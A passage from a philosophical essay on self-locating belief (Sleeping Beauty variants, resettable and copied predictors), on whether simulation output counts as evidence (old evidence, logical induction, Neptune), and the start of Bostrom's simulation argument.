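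Another of his cases involves a prisoner without a clock. The guard will turn the light off at midnight if a coin lands heads and leave it on if it lands tails. At half past eleven the light is on, and the prisoner thinks there is a 1/5 chance (an invented figure) that midnight has passed. The probability of heads with the light still on is 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5, and the probability of tails is 1/2, so his credence in heads is 4/9. At six o'clock his credence was 1/2, and he could have predicted then that it would drop.

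The prisoner seems to have learned only that time has passed, which would also make his case a counterexample to the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, argues that the prisoner does learn something about the world. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that Arntzenius's cases require only conditioning on evidence.

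Betting arguments don't successfully defend Reflection. As *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains, one can construct a series of bets on which anyone who violates the principle is certain to lose money. Philosophers usually take this as proof of incoherence, but there are so many good counterexamples to Reflection that the argument is suspect.

The conflict with Reflection is therefore a weak objection to 1/3. The conflict matters more for a predictor that someone could reset, because Shangri-La shows that the mere possibility of tampering can remove a justified certainty. A predictor can safely discard every world that doesn't match its record only if the record is reliable.

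### A counterexample to the thesis and a defence

Titelbaum uses Sleeping Beauty to argue that the Relevance-Limiting Thesis is false, without assuming any rule for treating places alike. He begins with the difficulty that Lewis noticed, that Bayes's rule doesn't suit beliefs whose truth changes with time. Olga wakes up and sees her clock blinking "6 a.m.", and the blinking means that it reset during the night. Later she wakes again, and the clock shows "2 p.m." She can't work out how confident to be that it is afternoon by conditioning on the clock now showing 2 p.m., because at the first waking she gave that a probability of zero.

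He replaces ordinary conditioning with two rules. Under the first, you may condition only if you have kept all your earlier certainties. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, note that statisticians had accepted a similar limit for some time. The second rule concerns sentences containing words like "now" and "today". You may leave such a sentence out of the calculation if, at each time, you are certain that it has the same truth value as some sentence that doesn't depend on the time. Olga can replace "now" with "the first time I wake" and later with "the second time I wake". Her credence that it is afternoon should therefore equal her earlier credence that it would be afternoon at her second waking, given that the clock showed 2 p.m. at that waking.

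When Beauty wakes, she can't replace "today" with a description that she is certain picks out the same day. She can do so on Sunday night, and again on Monday night if the researchers have told her the day. Titelbaum compares these two times directly. Once he replaces "today" with "Sunday" and "Monday", Beauty has no new certainties on Monday night, so her credence in heads must equal her credence on Sunday. Learning that it is Monday rules out the possibility that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday, so her credence in heads rises between Monday morning and Monday night. If it rises to its Sunday level, it must have been lower on Monday morning. Waking therefore lowered her credence in heads, although she learned only self-locating information.

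This argument gives a credence below 1/2 but not a particular number. It also assumes that one can compare Sunday with Monday night without considering the uncertain state in between. A follower of Lewis will reject this comparison because, on Lewis's view, Beauty reaches her Monday-night state by learning something she had been unsure about.

Lewis himself can't appeal to the thesis, however. As Titelbaum points out, "it is Monday" is self-locating, and Lewis lets it raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Only Bostrom's position, which keeps the probability at 1/2 throughout, is consistent with the thesis as stated. Bostrom argues that when Beauty learns it is Monday, she also learns that someone has told her so today. Titelbaum replies that she was always going to hear what day it was at some point after waking. From the additional fact she learns only that this moment has passed,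 which shouldn't affect her view of the coin.

His second argument gives Beauty a way to describe today. A friend rolls a die. If the result is odd, he leaves a red sheet of paper in her room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, and if it is even he swaps the colours. She wakes and sees red, so she can call today "the red paper day". The fact that she is awake on that day is not self-locating. If the coin landed tails, it was certain that she would be. If it landed heads, she is awake on the red paper day only if Monday is that day, which has a probability of 1/2. Her credence in heads becomes

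$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The calculation would be the same for blue. Titelbaum thinks the colored paper doesn't change the problem, so the answer without it is also 1/3.

Bradley defends a narrower thesis. Suppose you are at the start of a rollercoaster ride, can see the top of the loop, and are certain you will reach it. When you do, you learn "I am at the top", which was false before, but you always knew you would learn it at that point. Bradley argues that this kind of learning can never justify changing a belief about the world. If you instead don't know where you are and then find out, you should condition in the usual way, and your beliefs about the world may change.

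This distinction supports Lewis's two credences in heads. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking leaves her credence at 1/2. When she is then told that it is Monday, she learns something new, so her credence may rise to 2/3. Bradley is also willing to accept other conclusions of this kind, and he defends the Doomsday Argument.

The argument's weak point is its comparison of Beauty to someone on a rollercoaster. You know exactly where you are when you reach the top of the loop, whereas Beauty goes from knowing that it is Sunday to not knowing what day it is. Bradley acknowledges that the difficult cases all involve this imprecision about one's location. It may be why Beauty's credence should change, since today might be a day on which she would be awake only if the coin had landed tails. The restricted thesis can accommodate Beauty's case, but I don't think the rollercoaster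 shows that it should.

### Using every detail of the experience

Neal gets 1/3 in a different way. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, your evidence is that someone in the world has exactly your memories and perceptions, including the trivial ones, but not that this person is you.

One of Neal's examples shows how trivial details can replace the word "I". You are in an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 participants, each number being equally likely. Each participant tosses a coin three times alone in a room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition on some participant getting this sequence, a group of 20 becomes about seven times as likely as a group of one. Neal thinks the ratio should be 20 to 1, because a group of 20 had 20 times as many chances to recruit you. You get that ratio if you also include your age, hair colour, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding.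 Any given participant is so unlikely to have all these characteristics that the chance of someone having them is almost exactly proportional to the number of participants.

Something similar happens to Beauty. Suppose that when she wakes, a fly is crawling up the wall. Let *p* be the probability that any given waking includes this detail, independently of the coin and of any other waking. If the coin landed heads, she has one waking, and the probability that the detail occurs is *p*. If it landed tails, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². Heads and tails started out equally likely, so her credence in heads is

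$$\frac{p}{p + 2p - p^2} = \frac{1}{3 - p}$$

If *p* is 1, the detail was certain to occur and the answer is 1/2. As *p* gets smaller, the answer approaches 1/3. It gets there quickly. Suppose that the detail consists of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Random bits she notices | *p* | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.348 |
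| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.333 |

A real person notices far more than ten bits, so in practice Neal's answer is 1/3. With the coloured paper, a single bit is enough to give exactly 1/3, because the colours on the two days always differ. If the coin lands tails, she is therefore certain to wake to red on one of those days.

The same rule applies to worlds A and B, where the probability of A given the record alone is 1/2. Suppose each program also leaves one detail to chance, which occurs with probability *p* at each place, and the predictor observes it. A has one matching place where the detail could occur and B has three, so the probability of A becomes 1/(4 − 3*p* + *p*²). When *p* is small, this is close to 1/4, the SIA answer.

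### Why should a fly matter?

The fly has nothing to do with the coin, so it is odd that it should affect Beauty's opinion of how the coin landed. Neal can reply that the coin determines how many times Beauty wakes, and more wakings mean more chances for any particular detail to occur. He also holds that conditioning on additional information is always correct, because irrelevant information will make no difference.

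In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr thinks the effect is absurd and uses it against people who answer 1/2. In his example, Beauty's room has a skylight, and there are *n* equally likely kinds of weather. When she wakes, she learns that she is awake at least once in the weather she can see. If she conditions on that alone, her credence in heads is *n*/(3*n* − 1), which is Neal's formula with *p* = 1/*n*. Anyone who updates only on facts about the world should therefore have a credence close to 1/3 in any realistic case, since there will always be details to observe, such as shadows on the ceiling and traffic outside. The answer 1/2 would be correct only if Beauty were certain both wakings would be exactly alike.

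Dorr then supposes that she wakes with her eyes closed, in a state that is the same on both days. On this approach her credence in heads is 1/2. She knows that she will soon open her eyes, and that whatever weather she sees, her credence will fall to nearly 1/3. It seems irrational to wait for evidence before changing your credence when you already know what the change will be.

This can't happen with ordinary evidence, because if learning that it is sunny would lower your credence in heads, learning that it isn't must raise it. The requirement doesn't apply to Neal's rule because the facts it uses can both be true. With two equally likely kinds of weather, the probability that Beauty is awake at least once in sunshine is 5/8, and so is the probability that she is awake at least once in rain. Both are true if the coin lands tails and the weather changes between her awakenings. She is certain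 to learn one of these facts, and either one raises the probability of tails.

How she learns it then matters. Suppose that on Sunday she asks a friend to find out whether she will be awake at least once in sunshine, and the answer is yes. Her credence in heads should fall to 2/5. But if the friend picks one of her wakings at random and reports that it was sunny, her credence should stay at 1/2, because the report was equally likely whichever way the coin landed. Bradley argues that all evidence depends in this way on both what happened and how someone learned of it. Beauty looked up and saw whatever was there, without having chosen in advance to check for sunshine, which seems more like the second case.

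Neal doesn't need to accept either comparison, since nobody chose Beauty's waking at random. But his principle that additional information is harmless no longer settles the dispute, which is about what the information is. Dorr offers a better solution for people who answer 1/3, dividing evidence into a self-locating part and a part about the world. As the number of kinds of weather grows, the evidence about the world favours tails more strongly and the self-locating evidence favours it less, so their combined support for tails stays the same. On this view Beauty answers 1/3 whether her eyes are open or closed, and the fly is irrelevant.

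Neal has other arguments for 1/3 that don't depend on trivial details. In one, Beauty has a companion, the Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands, again with the drug in between. When the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, his credence in heads should be 1/3, because she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails and had a 1/2 probability of being awake if it landed heads. The two can talk and have the same information about the experiment, so Neal sees no reason for Beauty to disagree with the Prince. Someone who answers 1/2 has to say that the two should disagree, because only the Prince could have found Beauty asleep.

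His other example involves no drugs. A sailor visits two ports and stays with a different woman in each. He then tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know which city comes first. Your mother was certain to have a child if the coin landed tails and had a 1/2 chance if it landed heads, so the probability that you are an only child is 1/3. If you then learn that your city comes first, the probability rises to 1/2, just as the probability of heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2 for Elga's Beauty when she learns that it is Monday.

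The sailor's calculation is convincing, but it isn't quite the same as Beauty's. Your mother could have remained childless, so she learned something from your birth, whereas Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Neal regards the two wakings as children of the woman who went to sleep, neither of whom had to exist. People who think of them as two days in one person's life may disagree.

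Neal's rule also has a limited scope. Dorr notes that Bostrom's problem of big worlds applies to views of this kind. Neal responds by considering only universes too small to contain two observers with exactly the same memories. He thinks it may be impossible in principle for an experience to repeat exactly, and warns against relying on thought experiments that assume it can.

### Predictors that someone can reset or copy

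Exact repetition is fairly plausible if the predictor is a program that someone can restore to an earlier state and run again on the same input. Suppose its operators will run it once if a coin lands heads and 1,000 times if tails, resetting it after each run. They can toss the coin after the first run. Extending the arguments about Beauty to this case gives the following credences in heads.

| Position | During a run | After learning that it is the first run |
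|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/1,001 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 |
| Bostrom | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neal, identical runs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neal, runs with many random details | about 1/1,001 | about 1/2 |

On Elga's answer, the operators can make the predictor nearly certain of tails just by planning more runs. This resembles the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence in larger universes, although here the predictor is right in most of the runs that take place. On Lewis's answer, planning more runs has no effect until the predictor learns that this is the first run. It then becomes nearly certain that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. A predictor with that belief would lose heavily if it bet on the toss, and I think this is the worst result in the table.

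Bostrom's answer avoids both extremes, but it requires the predictor to ignore something it learns. Before the announcement, the predictor could have been in any of 1,000 runs if the coin landed tails. The announcement rules out 999 of them, yet tails stays exactly as probable as before. Bayes's rule over places doesn't permit this unless all the probability of tails was already on the first run. The predictor would have to abandon the rule for this kind of evidence or change the set of places it applies the rule to.

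Neal's answer depends on what goes into the record. A little random noise from a camera would distinguish the runs and lower the credence in heads to about 1/1,001. If a filter removed the noise before it reached the record, the credence would be 1/2. The filter has nothing to do with the coin or the number of runs, so it is hard to believe that it should matter so much.

Titelbaum describes a version of the problem in which the researchers wake Beauty only once but, if the coin lands tails, also make a perfect copy of her and wake it at the same time in an identical room. Beauty is now unsure who she is rather than what day it is, but he thinks the two problems have the same structure. Bradley maintains that knowing someone has duplicated you should not change your beliefs about the world.

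Copying makes Lewis's argument harder to state. Lewis starts from Beauty's credence on Sunday and asks what has happened since then to change it, but the copy didn't exist on Sunday, and its memories of that day are someone else's. Similarly, a copied predictor can't simply continue from its earlier probabilities, because it may not be the predictor that held them. Neal suggests asking what probabilities the information available now justifies, rather than treating the problem as one of updating.

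Dorr thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected amount of conscious, rational life in the universe doesn't depend on the coin. If Beauty knew that she was the only rational being who would ever exist, and that tails would double the length of her conscious life, he would say 1/2. A predictor that followed him would need to know about the world's other inhabitants before it could work out the effect of its own resets.

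## Whether the output of a simulation is new evidence

Running the programs for worlds A and B can change a predictor's forecast without adding anything to its record, so it is unclear whether the predictor should treat the output as evidence about which world is real.

### What a computation can add to a record

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about an unseen toss of a fair coin. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and an instrument that is right 90 per cent of the time indicates which of them is real. A reading reduces the uncertainty from one bit to 0.47 bits on average, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the world.

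Suppose a clerk copies the reading and gets one copy in ten wrong at random. The copy is correct 82 per cent of the time, when the instrument and the clerk are both right or both wrong, and it carries only 0.32 bits. By the data processing inequality, copying can lose information in this way but cannot add any.

*Conditional* mutual information measures what the copy adds for someone who already has the original reading, and here it is zero. That person should stay 90 per cent confident, whether or not the copy matches the reading.

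The output of a simulation is like the copy. Let *W* be the world, *O* the predictor's record and *S* the output. The computer calculates *S* from *O* and from programs that the predictor already has, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with *W*. Given *O*, any particular output is therefore equally probable in every world, and Bayes's rule gives

$$P(W \mid O, S) = \frac{P(S \mid O, W)}{P(S \mid O)} \times P(W \mid O) = P(W \mid O)$$

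The fraction equals 1 because its top and bottom are the same. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(W; S \mid O) = 0$$

This result is about what the computer printed. The fact that someone ran a simulation at all may be evidence of another kind.

The result also assumes a reasoner that is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it already knows every consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows that ordinary probability theory requires this, because if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Such a reasoner would have no use for simulations, because it would already know everything a program does from the program's text.

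### Two laws and ten symbols

Suppose a limited predictor has the record 0110100110 and is certain that one of two laws produced it. It gives each law a credence of 1/2.

The first law numbers the symbols from 0 and prints a 1 if the number's binary form has an odd count of 1s, and a 0 otherwise. The second law prints the binary digits of √2 after the point. Both are easy to run by hand.

| Law | First ten symbols |
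|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 0110100110 |
| Digits of √2 | 0110101000 |

The first law reproduces the record, and the second differs from it at the seventh symbol. The predictor's credence in the first law rises from 1/2 to 1, although the predictor has observed nothing new.

The output alone didn't favour the first law, because the digits of √2 begin 0110101000 whichever law governs the world. If the predictor had worked out both strings before observing anything, it would still have given each law 1/2, and it would have become certain when it observed the seventh symbol. With the record but no calculation, its credence was also 1/2. It needed both the record and the calculation, and it would have reached the same conclusion in either order. The record was the evidence, and the run computed the record's likelihood, which is 1 under the first law and 0 under the second. *Logical learning*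 is coming to know a consequence of what one already believed by computing it.

The order in which the predictor runs the laws does affect its credence along the way, and a partial computation can mislead it just as partial evidence can. Suppose the predictor runs the √2 law first and, until it sees them, treats the outputs of both laws as independent random bits. The first six symbols match the record. The probability of this match was 1 if the √2 law produced the record and 1/64 if the other law did. The predictor's credence in the √2 law therefore rises to 64/65, or about 98 per cent, then drops to zero when the next symbol doesn't match. If the predictor had run the two laws side by side, its credence would have stayed at 1/2 for the first six symbols.

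All of this is consistent with the theorem. The limited predictor assigned a match a much higher probability under one law than under the other, so the fraction in the formula wasn't 1. The output gave this predictor almost one bit of information, but would have given none to a reasoner who already knew the digits of √2.

### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a similar problem in 1980. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* quotes Glymour's complaint that Bayes's rule can't explain how scientists support new theories with facts they already know. For example, in 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity partly by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's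 theory implies.

If Einstein was already certain of the anomaly, its probability was 1, and so was its probability given his theory. Bayes's rule then leaves the theory's probability unchanged. But Einstein wrote that he had heart palpitations when he found that the anomaly followed from his equations, which suggests he thought he had learned something important.

Garber divides the problem into two questions. The first is why Mercury's orbit still supports the theory today, when everyone knows about both. He thinks the answer is roughly that if we hadn't known about the anomaly, discovering it would have made us more confident in the theory. The second is why a scientist's confidence goes up at a particular moment. Garber answers that the scientist discovers that the theory *implies* the old evidence. Someone who had designed the theory to produce this result would have known that from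 the start, so their confidence would not have gone up.

For this to work, a reasoner must be able to doubt a logical truth. Garber treats "*h* implies *e*" as a separate sentence with its own probability and ignores its internal structure. He requires only that anyone certain of both *h* and "*h* implies *e*" also be certain of *e*. In his numerical example, *e* is certain throughout, and the other probabilities are as follows.

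| | *h* implies *e* | *h* does not imply *e* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The scientist starts with a credence of 0.4 in *h*. Discovering the implication raises it to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Discovering that there is no such implication would lower it to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

Garber proves that, under mild conditions, probabilities of this kind always exist, but not that real scientists had them. To show that, one would have to check whether Einstein was at first unsure that his equations gave the right orbit for Mercury, and whether learning that they did made him more confident. Garber expects the historical details to support him but leaves the checking to others.

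### Worlds that nobody has ruled out yet

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops a more general approach that Ian Hacking suggested in 1967. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. If only logically possible worlds count, this argument makes it irrational to doubt any logical truth. Hacking preferred to count the worlds that a person hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means, and called these *personally possible*.

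Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student checking a complicated formula with a truth table. The student isn't irrational for being unsure at first and becoming surer with each of the four rows. On this approach, looking and calculating both shrink the set of personally possible worlds. A world in which the digits of √2 begin 0110100110 was personally possible for the predictor until it calculated them.

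Pettigrew also explains why Garber needs "*h* implies *e*" as a separate proposition. Suppose Einstein had credences only in his theory and in the anomaly. Learning that the theory implies the anomaly would rule out the case in which the theory is true and there is no anomaly. But he was already certain of the anomaly, so he gave that case a probability of zero, and ruling it out would not change his credences.

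Pettigrew responds to the objection that Hacking makes it rational to be lazy, since people who never calculate anything have no reason to be certain of any difficult truth. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Calculation isn't free, but Pettigrew argues that one should do it if the expected gain is greater than the cost. Suppose the predictor will win £10 for naming the right law. A guess is worth £5 on average and a completed run is worth £10, so the predictor should be willing to spend up to £5 on computing time. Pettigrew accepts that ideal agents, who have no limits on computation or memory, must still be logically omniscient.

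Some Bayesians think Glymour's problem never required such measures. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't solve it and that an ordinary Bayesian solution exists. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

Old evidence does seem manageable for a predictor that follows the four steps of simulation. The weights in step 1 don't depend on observations, so if the predictor thinks of a new world program after years of observing, it can still weight the program by its length and multiply this by the likelihood of the entire record. Having seen the record doesn't make its likelihood 1 under every program, and under the √2 law its likelihood is 0. But this only helps once the predictor has run the program. Garber and Hacking were also concerned with what the predictor may reasonably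 believe before then, and they left it a great deal of freedom.

### Betting on unfinished computations

Garrabrant and colleagues try to narrow this freedom. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will print when its program is known. The uncertainty is empirical if the input depends on an unseen coin toss, which no amount of thinking can settle. It is logical if the program computes, for example, whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, since the answer can be worked out by thinking alone.

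*Logical Induction* uses a stock market to set a standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Prices change from day to day as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Roughly, a reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits using an efficient strategy. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

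Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this criterion, and prove that any reasoner that meets it has several attractive properties. If nobody can find a quick way of predicting distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. The predictor that treated the digits of √2 as random bits followed the same policy. A reasoner that meets the criterion also learns to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones, so it shouldn't expect a planned computation to raise or lower its credence on average. This also holds in Garber's example, where the scientist expects to end up at 0.75 with probability 0.4 and at about 0.17 with probability 0.6, which averages to the starting credence of 0.4.

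The criterion also applies outside mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short presentation of the theory, mentions that reasoners that meet it can learn from observations in general, given enough time to think. In the limit, they do at least as well as the universal distribution that Solomonoff induction relies on.

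These guarantees concern the long run, and the known bounds on how long they take to hold are poor. The algorithm wastes computing resources and has no method for choosing which problem to work on next. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It doesn't help a predictor choose between two programs when there is only enough computing time to run one.

### What limited observers find in data

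More recent work measures what computation adds for limited observers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins by noting that the standard theory seems to make computation pointless. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned to beat the best human players using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. By the usual measures it gained almost no information, yet it ended up with a large network that contained something useful.

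Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity*. Among models that run within a fixed time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest description of some data, counting both the model itself and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model. What remains unpredictable within the limit counts as random, even if a simple rule produced it. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can apply these rules directly, but a limited one does better by learning about the objects that form on the grid, such as gliders, which move across it in predictable ways.

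On this measure, computation can increase information. This doesn't conflict with I(W; S | O) = 0, because epiplexity measures the structure an observer can extract from data, while the theorem concerns how much the data reveal about which world is real. A predictor too slow to simulate a galaxy particle by particle could improve its forecasts by learning from smaller runs how stars usually behave, even though that behavior follows from laws it already had.

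A limited predictor may also hold evidence that it can never use. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret key into a long string of bits. No efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptography depends on the assumption that they do. Suppose a world program uses one with a 128-bit key to produce the predictor's observations. An ideal predictor could test all the keys, and after a little more than 128 symbols it could probably identify the right one and predict the rest of the stream. A realistic predictor would have to test up to 3 × 10^38 keys, so it would keep giving each symbol a probability of about 1/2, even after its record contained enough information to identify the key.

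### Is a simulation an experiment?

Philosophers of science disagree about how simulations produce knowledge. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, discuss simulations that use random numbers, the kind that most resembles an experiment. They hold that we can learn about the world either by *discovery*, which requires contact with it, or by *inference*, which transforms what we already know. On their view, a simulation of pollen grains moving in a liquid must work by inference because it makes no contact with pollen.

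Beisbart and Norton argue that the random numbers are no exception, even though nobody knows them before drawing them, because it makes no difference where they come from. A roulette wheel, a Geiger counter and an arithmetical formula will all do, provided that the numbers have the right distribution. To illustrate this, they estimate π/4, the average value of √(1 − *x*²) when *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They got 0.816 and 0.773 in two trials with 100 numbers, and 0.7851 and 0.7875 with 10,000 numbers. The correct value is 0.7854. Their random numbers came from a formula that multiplies, adds and takes a remainder, so the whole procedure was arithmetic, together with an argument that a large sample is likely to give an accurate average.

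Other philosophers emphasise the similarities between simulations and experiments. According to Beisbart and Norton, Michael Dietrich reports that geneticists thought of their Monte Carlo simulations as much like ordinary experiments, and Paul Humphreys places such simulations somewhere between experiments and numerical methods. Margaret Morrison maintains that many computer simulations are experiments, because they draw on models in the same way. Another argument, similar to one Wendy Parker has given, is that a simulation depends on a physical machine that can go wrong. Beisbart and Norton reply that a machine can also go wrong when it adds two large numbers, and that this doesn't make addition an experiment.

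Some of the disagreement may come from the word "simulation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a broad sense of the word that covers the whole process of choosing a model, running it, studying the results and justifying the conclusions. Scientists usually compare the model with observations at some point in this process, so a simulation study in this sense can include new evidence even if the run itself adds none.

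A simulation's output can give a predictor new evidence if the machine's behaviour depends on which world is real. Suppose cosmic rays flip bits in the machine's memory and are more common in one candidate world than in another. The number of errors would then be evidence about which world is real, and the predictor would in effect be using its computer as a radiation detector. Similarly, Beisbart and Norton would count it as a real experiment if scientists used a physical source of random numbers because they didn't know its distribution and so couldn't imitate it with software. In ordinary cases, engineers try hard to prevent the hardware from affecting the result, and the inference view seems right.

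Simulations may still surprise people. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that a simulation is an argument and that scientists can gain new knowledge by running one. An argument can also be too long for anyone to follow. Beisbart and Norton mention Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, in which a computer solved about 100,000 separate problems. Twelve referees studied the proof for four years and couldn't confirm every part of it.

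### Data that the user didn't have

So far the predictor has known everything that went into its simulations, unlike most people who use simulations. Someone who looks at a weather forecast hasn't seen the thousands of pressure and temperature readings behind it, so for them the forecast is evidence about tomorrow's weather. Beisbart and Norton say that a simulation can return knowledge of the world only if someone put that knowledge in, but that person doesn't have to be the user.

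In this respect a simulation is like testimony. The clerk's copy of the instrument reading adds nothing for someone who saw the instrument, but someone who has seen only the copy should raise their confidence in the world it names from 50 to 82 per cent. For a simulation, I(W; S | O) is zero when *O* includes everything that went into the computation, but can be positive when *O* is only the user's own record.

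A predictor using someone else's simulation therefore needs to find out what data the builders used. If they tuned the simulation to observations the predictor already has, counting both the observations and the output would count the same evidence twice. The tuberculosis simulator's test for a match used the figures for 20 infected people. A doctor who had already taken those cases into account shouldn't treat the resulting transmission rates as independent confirmation.

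### Neptune

The discovery of Neptune in 1846 involved an old record, a long calculation and a new observation. Astronomers had tracked Uranus since its discovery in 1781, and by the 1840s it had drifted noticeably from the positions in their tables. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet would have to be. Le Verrier sent his result to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received it on 23 September and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

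The observed positions of Uranus were evidence that something was wrong with the tables of its orbit, and the calculation added no further evidence. A logically omniscient astronomer with the same observations, theory of gravity and assumptions would have known where to point the telescope without calculating. The astronomers of 1846 weren't logically omniscient, so they learned from the calculation that a single planet could explain the discrepancy and where to look for it.

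Some of the result came from the assumptions. Le Verrier and Adams both began with a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets. Le Verrier's predicted planet was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, whereas Neptune is only about 30 times as far, but the direction he predicted was close enough for astronomers to find it.

Even an astronomer who knew the result of every calculation would have learned something from the sighting, because the drift might have had another cause, such as gravity behaving differently so far from the Sun. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unknown planet and some other cause were equally likely before Galle looked. He had an 80 per cent chance of finding an uncharted planet close to the predicted spot if one was causing the drift, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if something else was. Seeing one would then favour Le Verrier's explanation by 800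 to 1.

Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury. In 1859 he reported the anomaly that Einstein later explained, and suggested that one or more unknown bodies near the Sun might be causing it. Astronomers searched for decades for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, but never confirmed that it existed. Again the anomaly was real and an unseen mass could have explained it, but this time the planet did not exist.

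### Ten thousand runs

Random numbers can make the output of a simulation look like a growing body of data. Suppose a third world-program, C, includes chance events, and the predictor's record occurs at two places in every run, C1 and C2. The next symbol at C2 is always a 0. The next symbol at C1 depends on so many chance events that the predictor can't calculate the probability of a 1 directly, so it runs the program 10,000 times and counts how often a 1 comes next at C1.

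If the true probability is *p* and there are *N* runs, the typical sampling error, which statisticians call the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For *p* near 1/2, an estimate from 10,000 simulation runs has a standard error of 0.005, so about 95 per cent of such estimates fall within 0.01 of the true value. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 0.0005 would take a million runs.

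Suppose the estimate is 0.500. Even if the predictor is certain that C is the real world, its forecast still depends on the probability it assigns to being at C1.

| Probability of being at C1 | Forecast of a 1 | Standard error, 10,000 runs | Standard error, 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |

More simulation runs make each forecast more precise but don't help the predictor choose between the rows. The two places have the same record, so the odds between them stay at their prior value.

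A programmer could hide this problem by making the program pick one of the two places at random in each run and report only what happens there. After 10,000 runs, about 25 per cent of the reports would show a 1. This figure depends on the programmer's decision to pick each place equally often, though the predictor might mistake it for a discovery about its situation. If the program picked C1 nine times out of ten, the figure would settle near 45 per cent just as reliably.

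## Simulations that contain copies of the predictor

A predictor that already has everything that went into a simulation learns nothing new from the output about which world is real. But running the simulation is also a physical event, and if the program is detailed enough, the states the machine passes through may include observers.

Suppose two computers print the same report of what happens in world B. One simulates the lives of all twelve observers step by step, while the other uses a mathematical shortcut to calculate the final symbols directly. We learn the same things about world B from either report. But if simulated people have experiences, the first computer has added twelve observers to the real world, and the second may have added none.

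A run can also be ordinary evidence, like any other laboratory result. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that machines can simulate a human mind, and that a first attempt has a 1 in 5 chance of working if they can. A success would make you certain that they can, and a failure would lower your confidence to about 44 per cent. Either result also bears on how many of the world's observers are simulated, and therefore on whether you are one of them.

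### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom published the best-known argument on this subject in 2003. It has four premises.

1. A mind doesn't need a brain. A computer that carries out the right processes has experiences too.
2. A technologically mature civilisation could afford to simulate its ancestors many times over. Bostrom estimated that simulating the minds of everyone in human history would take at most about 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second.
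3. Unless very few civilisations run such simulations, simulated people therefore greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.
4. If a fraction *x* of all people with experiences like yours are simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be *x*.

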